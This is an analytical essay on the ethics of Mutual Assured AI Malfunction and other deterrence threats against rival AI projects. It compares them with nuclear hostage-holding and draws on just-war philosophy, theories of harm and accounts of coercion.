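# Threatening a Rival's Economic Future Instead of Its People: The Ethics of Coercion in AI Deterrence

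## What does an AI deterrent threaten a rival with?

Deterrence means discouraging an act by changing what the other side expects it to lead to. Since 1945 the word has mostly referred to nuclear weapons. A government tries to prevent an attack by threatening a response so destructive that no attack could be worth it. Critics object that such a threat holds the other country's whole population hostage. In 2025 three American writers on AI policy described a different deterrent, for use against governments that race to build AI far more capable than people. It threatens AI projects, and through them a country's future growth and its rank in technology. Carrying out this threat would seem to kill few people. Whether that difference answers the hostage objection depends partly on ethics and partly on evidence about how lost income affects people.

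### Punishment, denial and the nuclear hostage

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards. A burglar who could steal the silver may still be deterred by the prospect of prison. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as a good safe does. Both require someone who can perceive the threat, weigh the consequences and change course. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), deterrence might therefore make no sense against an AI that has escaped human control. The deterrents discussed here are aimed at governments.

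Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the best-known case of deterrence by punishment. It arises when two nuclear states each have enough well-hidden weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike. Neither side can reliably block the other's missiles, so each relies on the threat to destroy the other in return.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic comparison of nuclear standoffs with an AI race, puts the logic in one equation. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, V the attacker's gain if it does, D the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and I the fixed cost of acting. The attacker breaks even when

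$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0$$

so striking pays only if the prize exceeds

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

In an invented example where I is 1 and D is 100, an attacker with a 90% chance (π) of disarming its enemy would be tempted by a prize worth about 12. With a 10% chance, the prize would have to be worth 910. As π approaches zero, the threshold rises without limit and both sides wait.

Most of the damage in D would fall on people in cities who did not start the dispute and cannot end it, and the threat works because their government does not want to lose them. They are hostages, because they are not responsible for the dispute but are threatened in order to control someone else's conduct. MAD depends on both sides' populations remaining hostages. Washington and Moscow agreed by treaty in 1972 to limit their missile defences, which left each side's cities open to the other's weapons.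 Philosophers disagree about whether holding people hostage in this way is wrong and, if so, why.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a technology founder) proposed the AI counterpart in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Much of the paper forecasts that states will make such threats whether or not anyone advises them to, and its recommendations are mostly about keeping the resulting standoff from escalating out of control.

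Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics. Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole access to it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including weapons that neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent. Other states could not rely on its promise to behave; in their example, Russia would not trust American assurances. The most likely route to such a lead is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. A recursion might turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals could not overcome. It might also leave nobody in control of the resulting AI, which would alarm even the leader's allies.

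That gives rivals a motive, and Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals also have the means. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They argue that a government that knows all this will expect a rival to wreck any open bid for dominance, and will hesitate to make one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critical piece, also attributes the deterrent effect to each side's awareness of what the other would do.

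The forecast is open to doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let one country dominate the rest. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They also point out that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe something close to its premises, because a government that sees AI as an ordinary industry won't fear sabotage or threaten it.

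In the MAIM proposal, the possible actions form an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to broader hostility, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, includes the energy infrastructure that AI training needs among the possible targets of a physical strike. The paper also advises states to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger few bystanders.

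MAIM's advice to move the target away from cities is probably its clearest contrast with MAD. Nuclear deterrence relies on the exposure of cities, but a threat to an AI project is just as effective when the project is far from them. The top rung of the escalation ladder fits this approach badly, because threatening a rival's ports or banks does not stop a training run and can only make the rival's government wish it had stopped the run itself.

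Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected that MAIM lacks two things nuclear deterrence relies on, dependable retaliation and a way to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and needs neither. States disrupt a project when they judge it an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a government even if it will never learn who the saboteur was. They compare this to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps explain why such a threat has to take effect early. It describes the loser of an AI race as having no credible second strike, because the winner dominates it in every domain.

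MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial. It deters a rival because an expensive project that will probably fail is a poor investment. If a state races anyway, Hendrycks and Khoja would have its rivals escalate their interventions to show that they are willing to go further. The two authors also count the resources the racing state must spend on protecting its project as part of the effect. This is partly a response to critics who think losing the programme would not be enough to deter anyone. Forcing a state to spend resources this way is closer to punishment, and the threat resembles punishment more as the interventions escalate.

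### Sanctions and strikes in later proposals

Writers since 2025 have added other tools. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most to secure AI systems. A national AI deterrence strategy is among their ten most important priorities, and they describe its absence as a significant gap in US policy. The strategy would commit the United States to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, if another state attacked AI infrastructure or stole an American model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work).

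Gekker and colleagues want to protect American AI from theft and sabotage, whereas under MAIM states threaten sabotage to hold a rival back. The sanctions in Gekker and colleagues' proposal are deterrence by punishment when imposed after a theft, and they affect people who had no part in it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who prefer an international agreement on AI to a race, also turn to sanctions. They note that there are few concrete ideas for enforcing such an agreement, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline familiar from other contexts.

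The most recent proposals return to direct intervention. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in late August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urges the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented the study as a call for air strikes, but the passages it quotes are more guarded. In them, Jacob Stokes, who wrote the study, discusses sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and lists missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option.

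In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion in a rival country might frighten a government as much.

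### What the rival stands to lose

The threats in these proposals put several different things at risk, and writers on AI deterrence tend to run them together.

The most obvious thing an AI deterrent threatens is a rival's AI facility and the work inside it. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that the Project Rainier site in Indiana, which Anthropic and Amazon run, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. The article also describes attacks on data centres. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and services failed across the region. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates, part of the Stargate project, but did not strike it. The article does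 not connect the attacks with a bid for superintelligence, so they are weak evidence about MAIM. However, the outages show that the losses extended beyond the owner's property.

A second loss is the growth that the project would have brought, though expectations of it vary enormously. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Economic growth might follow, if physical resources allowed. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. CNAS puts growth first among five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China, but stresses that a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and might fail.

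An AI deterrent threatens a rival with forgone growth, which is income the country would have gained, not income it already has. This growth may be delayed more than permanently lost, since algorithms and chips keep improving without giant data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow AI progress, not end it. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would raise a country's growth from 3 to 10 per cent a year, and that sabotage delays this by two years. After two years, the country is 6 per cent richer instead of 21 per cent richer. If growth then runs at 10 per cent on either path, income in every later year is about 12 per cent lower than it would have been without the sabotage, though it never falls below its starting level.

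Technological standing is separate from economic growth. It is a country's rank in technology relative to others, so one country can gain it only if another loses it. MAIM is meant mainly to threaten a rival's standing, because its purpose is to prevent the rival's dominance, not its prosperity. A country can lose growth without losing standing. If the United States and China both halted their most advanced projects, their relative ranks might not change, but both would forgo whatever growth the projects promised.

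Espionage and quiet sabotage need not kill anyone, but a missile might kill the staff of even a remote data centre, and an attack on a power station could harm people who depend on it for heating or hospital care. The larger danger is escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI projects will become so secure that cyberattacks and sabotage no longer work. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missiles alone, and one side might fire on a data centre in the mistaken belief that the other was training a forbidden system there. Both of the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so MAIM would operate alongside the nuclear hostage arrangement, and its failure could lead to nuclear war.

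### Disabling threats, leverage threats and the argument to test

Two threats can cost a country the same amount of money and still work differently. A disabling threat is a threat to stop a dangerous project, and it would serve its purpose even if nobody became poorer. Suppose one state warns another that it will sabotage any training run in which AI systems design their own successors. If a third party repaid the full cost of the sabotage, the state that made the threat would still have achieved its aim, because the run would be over.

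A leverage threat works only because the population or the economy would suffer if the threatening state carried it out. Suppose a state warns that it will cut a rival's banks off from international payments until the rival halts the run. If a benefactor shielded the rival from the harm, the threat would fail, since a country that sanctions do not hurt has no reason to give way. Leverage and disabling threats differ in what makes them effective, not in how much damage they do. A disabling attack on a power station would still be disabling even if it blacked out a whole region. Most of the threats on MAIM's ladder are disabling, but the top rung looks like leverage, as do most economic sanctions.

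With these distinctions in place, the case for thinking AI deterrence morally better than nuclear deterrence comes down to three premises:

1. Hostage-holding is wrong because it threatens innocent people with death.
2. AI deterrence threatens prosperity, not death.
3. No other objection to hostage-holding applies to threats against prosperity.

If all three are true, AI deterrence escapes the hostage objection.

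This argument is a reconstruction. Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM's threat of sabotage on other grounds, as self-defence against a bid for total power. But the argument comes naturally when one compares a disabled data centre with a burned city.

The argument fails without the premise about other objections, which is easy to overlook. If hostage-holding is wrong partly because it uses people as instruments for steering their government, a threat to their livelihoods might use them in the same way, even if nobody died. The claim that AI deterrence threatens prosperity rather than death is also partly factual, and the upper rungs of the ladder already cast doubt on it. Even without a missile strike, the claim would be false if poverty on the scale that a deterrent threatens kills people.

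## What is wrong with holding a population hostage?

The argument for AI deterrence rests first on the claim that holding people hostage is wrong because it threatens innocent people with death. Critics of nuclear deterrence cite the deaths, but they also raise other objections, such as that governments use foreign civilians as tools or that those civilians were never asked for their consent.

### Ramsey's babies and Walzer's normal lives

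The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey asked his readers to imagine a holiday weekend on which nobody was killed or injured on the roads. Every driver had become careful after finding a baby tied to the front bumper of their car. In this example, no baby is harmed, and many people live who would otherwise have died. Ramsey thought the scheme would still be wrong, because it makes the babies the object of attack and uses them merely as a means of restraining the drivers. If nuclear deterrence has the same structure, decades of peace would not be enough to justify it.

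The political theorist Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, quotes the example and argues that it misdescribes deterrence in two ways, one of which concerns what happens to the hostages. Ramsey's babies are captives, and the experience would probably scar them for life. German officers in the Franco-Prussian War also held captives when they forced civilians to ride on military trains to deter saboteurs. But Americans and Russians under nuclear deterrence are "hostages who lead normal lives". Nobody confines or injures them, and most hardly notice the threat. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm had warned that living under it would make people frightened and callous, but Walzer knew of no evidence that it had. He concludes that nobody can condemn deterrence for what it does to its hostages.

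The legal definition of hostage-taking fits the babies better than it fits whole populations. A 1979 United Nations convention defines it as detaining someone to compel a third party to do something or refrain from it, according to Good Authority, a politics website. Neither a nuclear deterrent nor a threat to a country's economy detains anyone. If captivity were the only thing wrong with taking hostages, both would be acceptable.

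Walzer's other disagreement with Ramsey is about intention. If a baby on the bumper died, its death would be an accident, since none of the drivers sets out to kill it. A nuclear deterrent requires people who stand ready to kill the hostages on purpose. Walzer therefore compares deterrence to a state that tries to prevent murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. Such a policy would be repugnant even if it worked so well that the police never killed anyone. He thinks the threat itself is wrong, because the people who make it have committed themselves to murder. Automating the retaliation would not change this, since the people who designed and ordered the system would still have planned the killing.

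A commitment to murder is a commitment to kill, and a readiness to kill explains much of what is wrong with nuclear threats. But a small change to Walzer's example counts against the view that death is what matters. Suppose the state threatens to bankrupt the murderer's family and friends instead of killing them. This policy is far less terrible, and no official has pledged to murder anyone. It still punishes people for a crime they did not commit, and I expect most voters would reject it for that reason.

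Walzer does not call for immediate nuclear disarmament. A country without a deterrent has no defence against an enemy willing to use nuclear weapons, and he calls this situation a supreme emergency, a danger so grave that it can override the ordinary rules of war. The threat remains immoral during the emergency, and governments have a duty to look for other ways of keeping the peace. A defender of MAIM might claim a similar emergency if a rival's superintelligence could neutralize every other country's weapons. By Walzer's reasoning, a threat to the rival's population would then be excusable only while no milder measure would work. That condition is hard to meet when a state could sabotage the AI project instead.

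### Kavka and Lee on threats that work

Some critics make the separate objection that it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what it would be wrong to do. New Oxford Review's *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* illustrates this with a bank robber who takes a hostage. The philosopher Gregory Kavka gives the best-known reason to doubt this principle in an essay from *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* that he first published in 1978.

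Usually an intention matters because of the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also changes what other people do, and if it succeeds, the occasion for the act never arises. Kavka describes a situation in which four things are true:

1. A defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people, because a bluff would fail, if it is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
2. The intention is very likely to prevent the offence.
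3. The stakes are very large, and a comparison of likely consequences strongly favours having the intention.
4. Carrying out the threat would be wrong.

Kavka argues that in this situation it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. He assumes that when a disaster involving serious injustice threatens, people should do whatever has the best consequences, provided they run at most a small risk of committing an act that is evil in itself. He doubts that many real situations meet all four conditions, since bluffing usually has a fair chance of success. He also admits that his conclusion conflicts with ordinary beliefs about virtue, since it implies that a good and rational person could not form the required intention without first becoming a worse person.

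Kavka's defence is, oddly, better suited to a terrifying threat that almost always works than to a moderate threat, such as one against a rival's prosperity, that a government may well have to carry out. A state that expects to impose sanctions every few years can't claim that intending to impose them will keep it from having to do so. If those sanctions would be wrong, the risk of doing wrong isn't small, and if they would be permissible, the state doesn't need Kavka's argument.

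In *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence* (1985), the philosopher Steven Lee points out that threatening nuclear retaliation seems rational, but retaliating after the threat has failed does not. An opponent who understands this has no reason to believe the threat, yet people also believe that nuclear deterrence works. Lee calls this a paradox. Threats to a rival's economy mostly avoid it, because a government could still gain something by imposing sanctions or disabling a data centre after the threat had failed. This makes such threats easier to believe, but it also makes governments more likely to carry them out.

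Lee also treats nuclear deterrence as hostage-holding in his book *Morality, Prudence, and Nuclear Weapons*. Lee's chapter *The moral problem* describes a conflict within morality as well as one between morality and self-interest. Deterrence looks justified by its consequences if it serves a nation's security better than giving it up would. But it looks unjustified by deontological standards, which concern what people may do to one another even when the results are good.

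In a later chapter, *The logic of deterrence*, Lee makes the conflict depend partly on whether deterrence in fact serves a nation's interests. If it does not, the argument from consequences fails too, and both kinds of judgement would allow the nation to abandon deterrence. Proof that deterrence works would strengthen the argument from consequences, but the people under threat would still have the same complaint. Similarly, evidence that MAIM prevents a dangerous AI race might outweigh a population's complaint about being threatened, but it would not show that the complaint was mistaken.

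### Five objections to holding hostages

People commonly raise at least five objections to holding a population hostage. A threat could be open to some of them and not to others, so they are easier to assess one at a time.

The most obvious problem with a deterrent that holds a population hostage is that it exposes innocent people to a risk of death. Kavka distinguishes two ways of running such a risk. Someone who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger risks killing a pedestrian by accident, while a young man who joins a violent gang risks becoming someone who kills on purpose. For Kavka, a defender who trains himself to be willing to retaliate is like the gang member, and most people would judge him more harshly than the driver.

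This objection applies only to threats that could kill people. A threat that could only make people poorer would not put their lives at risk, and lost income, unlike a lost life, can be regained. But if the poverty could kill people, the objection applies, and it matters how often governments carry out each kind of threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a government carries out a nuclear threat that would kill 50 million people. The expected number of deaths is 5,000. A 1 in 4 chance that it imposes sanctions that would kill 20,000 people has the same expected toll. A milder threat therefore doesn't always mean fewer expected deaths, though expected deaths are not all that matters, since 50 million deaths at once could end a society. Walzer thought people would not have accepted nuclear deterrence for long if governments had needed to kill millions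 every so often to prove they were serious.

Ramsey's complaint was that the scheme uses babies as tools. But his example both uses the babies and puts them in danger of death, so it can't show which of these makes the scheme wrong. We can separate the two by imagining that each bumper instead has a sensor that empties a stranger's bank account in a crash. Drivers would still be careful, though perhaps a little less so, and the scheme would put nobody's life in danger. The strangers could still complain that the authorities were using them to control other people's driving.

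The complaint about using people as tools therefore applies even when nobody would die, though it does seem to require serious harm. When train drivers strike, they inconvenience passengers to put pressure on an employer. Many people think they are entitled to do this, partly because the drivers are withholding their own labour and partly because missing a day's work is a fairly small loss for a passenger. If the strike left villages without food, far fewer people would defend it. The complaint also applies only where the threat works through people's hardship, which is true of leverage threats but not of disabling ones.

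Critics also object that a deterrent targets people who are not responsible for the dispute. Walzer points out that the gallows, unlike nuclear deterrence, in principle threatens only the guilty. One reply is that citizens share responsibility for what their country does. Even if that is true of adults who vote, it is not true of children. Gerald Dworkin adds in *Nuclear Intentions* that the reply could never cover people in other countries, whom radioactive fallout or a nuclear winter would also harm. Economic damage crosses borders too, and a collapse in one large economy would put people out of work at its suppliers and customers abroad.

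Walzer reports that the Nuremberg judges convicted people of planning or waging aggressive war only if they belonged to Hitler's inner circle or were important enough that their refusal would have made a significant difference. Legal guilt is not the same as moral blame, and Walzer is unsure where the line should fall. But by a similar standard, only some ministers, the heads of a few companies and perhaps a few leading engineers would be responsible for a race to superintelligence. Threatening to freeze those people's assets would largely meet the objection, but threatening the whole economy would not, even if no one died.

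Some nuclear strategists have tried to meet the same objection by changing the target. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan (2023) proposes that the United States target an adversary's military power and senior political leaders instead of relying on the mass killing of civilians. Changing who would suffer would make sense for economic threats as well.

Proportionality, a separate test from responsibility, requires that force be proportional to the good it is meant to achieve. Jeff McMahan's *Deterrence and Deontology* lists it as one of two traditional criteria for conduct in war, either of which the use of nuclear weapons might violate. Any serious harm can fail this test if the good is small enough. Killing tens of millions of people would almost always fail it, while a lost year of growth might pass if the threat prevented a catastrophe.

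Ramsey and Walzer disagreed about how to apply the proportionality test to threats. Ramsey argued that a threat can be proportionate even if carrying it out would not be. The deaths from attacking a missile base have to be proportionate to the value of destroying that base, but he thought that if a country only threatens the attack, the deaths could be weighed against the value of world peace. Walzer replied that this leaves no limit on the number of people a government may threaten to kill, provided it does not aim at them. The same reasoning could remove the limit on economic threats. Few people would think that halting one training run justified ruining an economy, but almost any threat seems proportionate when weighed against preventing human extinction.

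Finally, the people under threat never consented. This objection applies to any kind of harm, but consent may matter even more when the harm is financial. If I agree to stake my savings in a card game and lose, the winner hasn't wronged me, but a friend who stakes them without asking me wrongs me before the cards are dealt. It is much less clear that a person's agreement would make it acceptable to kill him as a warning to his government.

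A defender of deterrence can reply that a reasonable person would have agreed to it, because it makes everyone safer. This is more plausible for an economic threat than for a nuclear one. Someone in a rival country might well accept a small chance of losing a tenth of her income in return for protection from an AI that nobody can control. But she might think the danger is exaggerated, or trust her own country to win the race and share the proceeds. Nobody has asked her, and a guess about what she would have said is not consent. People under nuclear deterrence get on with their lives, but that is not consent either, because they cannot opt out.

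The objections compare as follows when the threatened harm changes from death to poverty.

| Objection | Does the harm have to be death? | What happens if the threat is poverty? |
|---|---|---|
| It imposes a risk of death | Yes | The objection fails, unless the poverty kills |
| It uses people as tools | No | It survives if the threat works through serious hardship |
| It targets those not responsible | No | It survives for threats to a whole economy |
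| The harm is disproportionate | No | It depends on the size of the loss and what the threat prevents |
| They never consented | No | It survives |

A threat to impoverish a population can be wrong as hostage-holding even if everyone survives, because losing a home or a pension is a serious harm. Someone who thinks death is essential could reply that the objections in the table are too weak to matter without it. The objections are weaker when the harm is small. If a government could prevent a war by threatening to fine every foreign citizen one dollar, hardly anyone would worry about consent. But this shows only that the harm has to be serious. The premise that hostage-holding is wrong because it threatens death is therefore incomplete.

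### A kidnapper who threatens savings

Suppose a criminal wants a prison guard to unlock a gate. In one version, he threatens to kill the guard's daughter. In another, he has broken into the family's bank account and threatens to empty it. He has no captive and nobody's life is in danger, but the family would lose the money for its rent and the daughter's education.

Threatening the savings is less bad but still wrong, for the reasons in the table. The criminal is using the daughter's prospects to control her father, though she is not responsible for the gate and has not agreed to risk anything for it. The harm is also disproportionate, because the criminal's aim has no value to weigh against it.

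The criminal's bad goal may be influencing this judgement. Suppose instead that the guard has hidden a bomb in a crowded station, and the police can make him reveal the bomb's location only by threatening his family. Many people who would forbid the police to kill his daughter, whatever the result, might allow them to threaten the family's savings. The daughter could still complain that the police had used her, but saving hundreds of lives might outweigh that complaint, especially if they promised to repay her.

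It matters a great deal whether a threat is to life or to money, even though this doesn't decide whether the threat is hostage-holding. A good enough purpose can more easily justify a financial threat, and the threatener can offer compensation. This is probably why AI deterrence seems so much more acceptable than nuclear deterrence. The people who make the threat must still show that their purpose is as good as finding the bomb and that a less harmful threat would not work.

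The example also assumes that losing the savings would do only financial harm. If the daughter has diabetes and the account pays for her insulin, emptying it might kill her. The criminal might make the threat in the same words without knowing about the insulin, but he would now be putting her life at risk, and the objection that seemed no longer to apply would apply again.

### Counter-recovery targeting

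In the 1970s, the United States aimed nuclear weapons at the Soviet economy's ability to recover after a war, an approach known as counter-recovery targeting. The stated target was the country's economic future, which is also what an AI deterrent threatens.

But an economy's capacity to recover depends on physical things such as refineries, power stations, factories and railways, and on people who can run them. Many of these places are close to where the workers live. In an invented example, two refineries have the same output, one in a desert with 200 employees and the other on the edge of a city of half a million. Destroying either would reduce the fuel supply by the same amount, so a planner could describe both attacks in the same economic terms. But the first attack might kill 200 people, and the second, with a nuclear weapon, might kill 100,000.

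The number of Soviet deaths would have depended on how many weapons the United States used, how powerful they were, where they landed and whether people had reached shelter. None of these can be inferred from the phrase "counter-recovery". Some deaths would also have come later, because survivors need fuel and transport to get food and keep warm. Kavka lists the setback to the world's economic recovery alongside the deaths of many millions of innocent civilians as reasons against nuclear retaliation, and the same weapons would cause both.

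A threat to destroy an economy with nuclear weapons is open to every objection in the table, including the one about death. An AI deterrent need not be as bad, because sabotage can be done without explosions. But describing a target in economic terms leaves out who lives nearby and what they depend on, whether the target is a Soviet refinery or a power station that supplies a data centre.

Ramsey had already faced this problem in response to strategists who, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, proposed aiming nuclear weapons at military installations and major economic targets instead of entire cities. He was willing to allow attacks on isolated economic targets if the harm was proportionate. "Isolated" here means that few people are nearby, whatever the target's economic value. MAIM's advice to build data centres far from cities follows the same principle, and it makes an attack on a data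 centre much easier to justify than an attack on a city's power supply.

But a threat that spares people can be too weak to deter. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, asks whether any use of nuclear weapons is both ethically justified and extensive enough to deter an aggressor. Ramsey thought so, but only because he expected attacks on military targets to kill many civilians nearby. He argued that the prospect of these deaths would be enough to deter, even though nobody would aim at the civilians. Walzer answered that if a strategy depends on those deaths to work, its designers are responsible for them. He added that by making nuclear war seem limited and morally acceptable, strategists also made it more tempting to start one.

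AI deterrence could follow the same pattern. A government might accept the loss of a remote data centre and build another. Its rivals might then target the regional power grid, partly because millions of people depend on it. They could still call the grid an economic target, but they would be relying on the danger to the population, much as Ramsey relied on the danger to civilians near the missile bases.

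## Is lost growth a harm, or only a benefit withheld?

Most objections to hostage-holding apply only if the harm is serious, though it does not have to be death. A defender of AI deterrence might therefore reply that lost growth is not a harm. A country that grows more slowly than it hoped keeps everything it had, and perhaps nobody owed it the additional growth. Whether this reply works depends on the baseline, the situation to which we compare the outcome.

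### Worse off than what?

Most philosophers who write about harm compare what happened to someone with what would have happened otherwise. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh gives the standard version, called the counterfactual comparative account: a person suffers a harm if and only if some event occurs without which she would have been better off. Forgone growth is a harm by this test. Suppose an engineer earns $30,000 today and would have earned $60,000 in 2045 if her country's AI projects had gone ahead. Another state sabotages them, and she earns $50,000 instead. She is $10,000 worse off than she would have been, even though her income has risen.

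This account counts too many things as harm. If a neighbour thinks of giving you a car and changes her mind, you are worse off than if she had gone through with it, but she hasn't harmed you. Despite such objections, the London School of Economics notice *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), about a new objection by Adam Wingårdh, still describes counterfactual accounts as dominant.

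The main alternative compares people with their own past. *What it means for an event to harm* defends an account of this type, on which an event harms someone by making her worse off than she was before. This explains why the neighbour who keeps her car does no harm, and it implies that the engineer has lost nothing. But it misses some obvious harms. If a nurse earns a bonus and a clerk diverts it to his own account before it reaches her, she is no poorer than she was last month, but he has harmed her.

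The nurse's bonus differs from the neighbour's car because the hospital owed her the bonus. One could therefore define harm as leaving someone with less than others owe them. Lost growth would then be a harm only if the population had a claim to it.

In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman proposes that you harm someone if you leave her worse off than if you had done nothing to her, a baseline that does not mention rights. By this test, the clerk harmed the nurse, but the neighbour did not harm you. How a country lost its growth therefore matters. A state that wrecks a rival's laboratory harms the people who would have gained from the research, while a state that keeps its discoveries to itself does not harm anyone by doing so. This view seems closest to what most people think, though it is not always clear what counts as doing nothing.

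### Slower growth and a sudden fall

Suppose a country with an income of 100 would have grown by 4 per cent a year, and a rival's interference reduces this to 3 per cent. After 25 years its income is

$$100 \times 1.03^{25} \approx 209 \quad\text{instead of}\quad 100 \times 1.04^{25} \approx 267$$

This is about 21 per cent less than it would have been, but more than double what it was at the start. The country has therefore suffered a large harm on the counterfactual account but none on the historical account.

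Now suppose that the country loses 21 per cent of its income immediately and then grows at 4 per cent again.

| Years from now | Growth of 4% | Growth of 3% | Immediate fall of 21%, then growth of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| 5 | 122 | 116 | 96 |
| 10 | 148 | 134 | 116 |
| 25 | 267 | 209 | 209 |

Slower growth and the sudden fall lead to the same income in the end, but the sudden fall is much worse to live through. After the fall, people are poorer than they are today for about six years, while they still have the rents and debts they took on when they earned more. Over the 25 years, the fall also costs the country more than nine times its present annual income, compared with nearly six times for slower growth.

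A historical baseline explains what is especially bad about a sudden fall, but it is hard to believe that slower growth does people no harm. Suppose a region will get its first hospital when national income doubles. At 4 per cent growth this takes about 18 years, and at 3 per cent it takes more than 23. People who need a hospital during those extra years would not see the delay as merely a benefit withheld.

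Forgone growth therefore seems to count as a loss, but usually a less serious one than an equal fall in present income. How serious it is also depends on how poor people are and on whether lower incomes cause deaths, which is a factual question. The choice of baseline affects death counts too, including the disputed figures for Iraqi children in the 1990s.

### Nozick and Wertheimer on threats

The philosopher Robert Nozick used a baseline for a different purpose in his essay "Coercion" (1969). He wanted to tell threats from offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his definition, in which one party, P, coerces another, Q, if and only if:

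1. P aims to keep Q from doing something.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do it.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make the consequence less likely.

A threat and an ordinary sale can have the same structure. A robber will hurt you unless you pay, and a travel agent won't give you a holiday unless you pay. Nozick distinguished them by asking whether refusal would leave you worse off than in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". People who keep their money don't normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. They don't normally get free holidays either, so the travel agent is making an offer.

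The word "expected" can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

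The example matters for MAIM because Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Predictability is a poor excuse for threatening sabotage, even if a state that races should expect sabotage and the threat therefore leaves it no worse off than it could have predicted. A government that disrupted a rival's data centres every month, and then offered to skip a month in return for a concession, would be threatening its rival just as the slave owner threatens his slave.

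Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses a two-part test with a moral baseline. First, a proposal is a threat if the proposer says that, if the recipient refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. Second, the threat coerces her only if it leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in. According to the notes to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Wertheimer thought several baselines could be useful, depending on what is at issue.

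Wertheimer's test gives better answers than a prediction does, but applying it requires knowing what rights people have. Two governments that disagree about whether China has a right to buy American chips will disagree about whether refusing to sell them is a threat, even if both apply the test.

### Destroying a rival's data centre

A state that destroys a rival's data centre takes something the rival owns. The rival is worse off than it was before, than it would have been, and than if the attacker had done nothing. Unless the attacker has a special justification, the rival is also worse off than it ought to be. A credible warning that the state will attack if the rival carries out a certain training run is therefore a threat on both Nozick's and Wertheimer's accounts.

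An attack without a warning would not be coercion in Nozick's sense, since it would work by force and not through the victim's choice. Some earlier writers counted direct force as coercion too. Either way, the victim has lost the building, so the complaint about harm still applies.

Defenders of MAIM can argue that if a project is likely to produce an AI that nobody can control, its owners have no right to continue it, so stopping them does not leave them worse off than they ought to be. A population may also have no claim to growth that its government could get only by endangering everyone else, just as a family has no claim to the money a parent would have made from a robbery.

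This is a good argument for stopping a reckless training run, but it doesn't justify everything a missile would destroy. The same data centre might also process a bank's payments or store a hospital's records, which endangers nobody. Sabotage that corrupts only the run is much easier to justify. The argument also assumes that the project is reckless. If a government stops a safe one by mistake, or to protect its own companies, it has destroyed property and growth that the other country did have a claim to.

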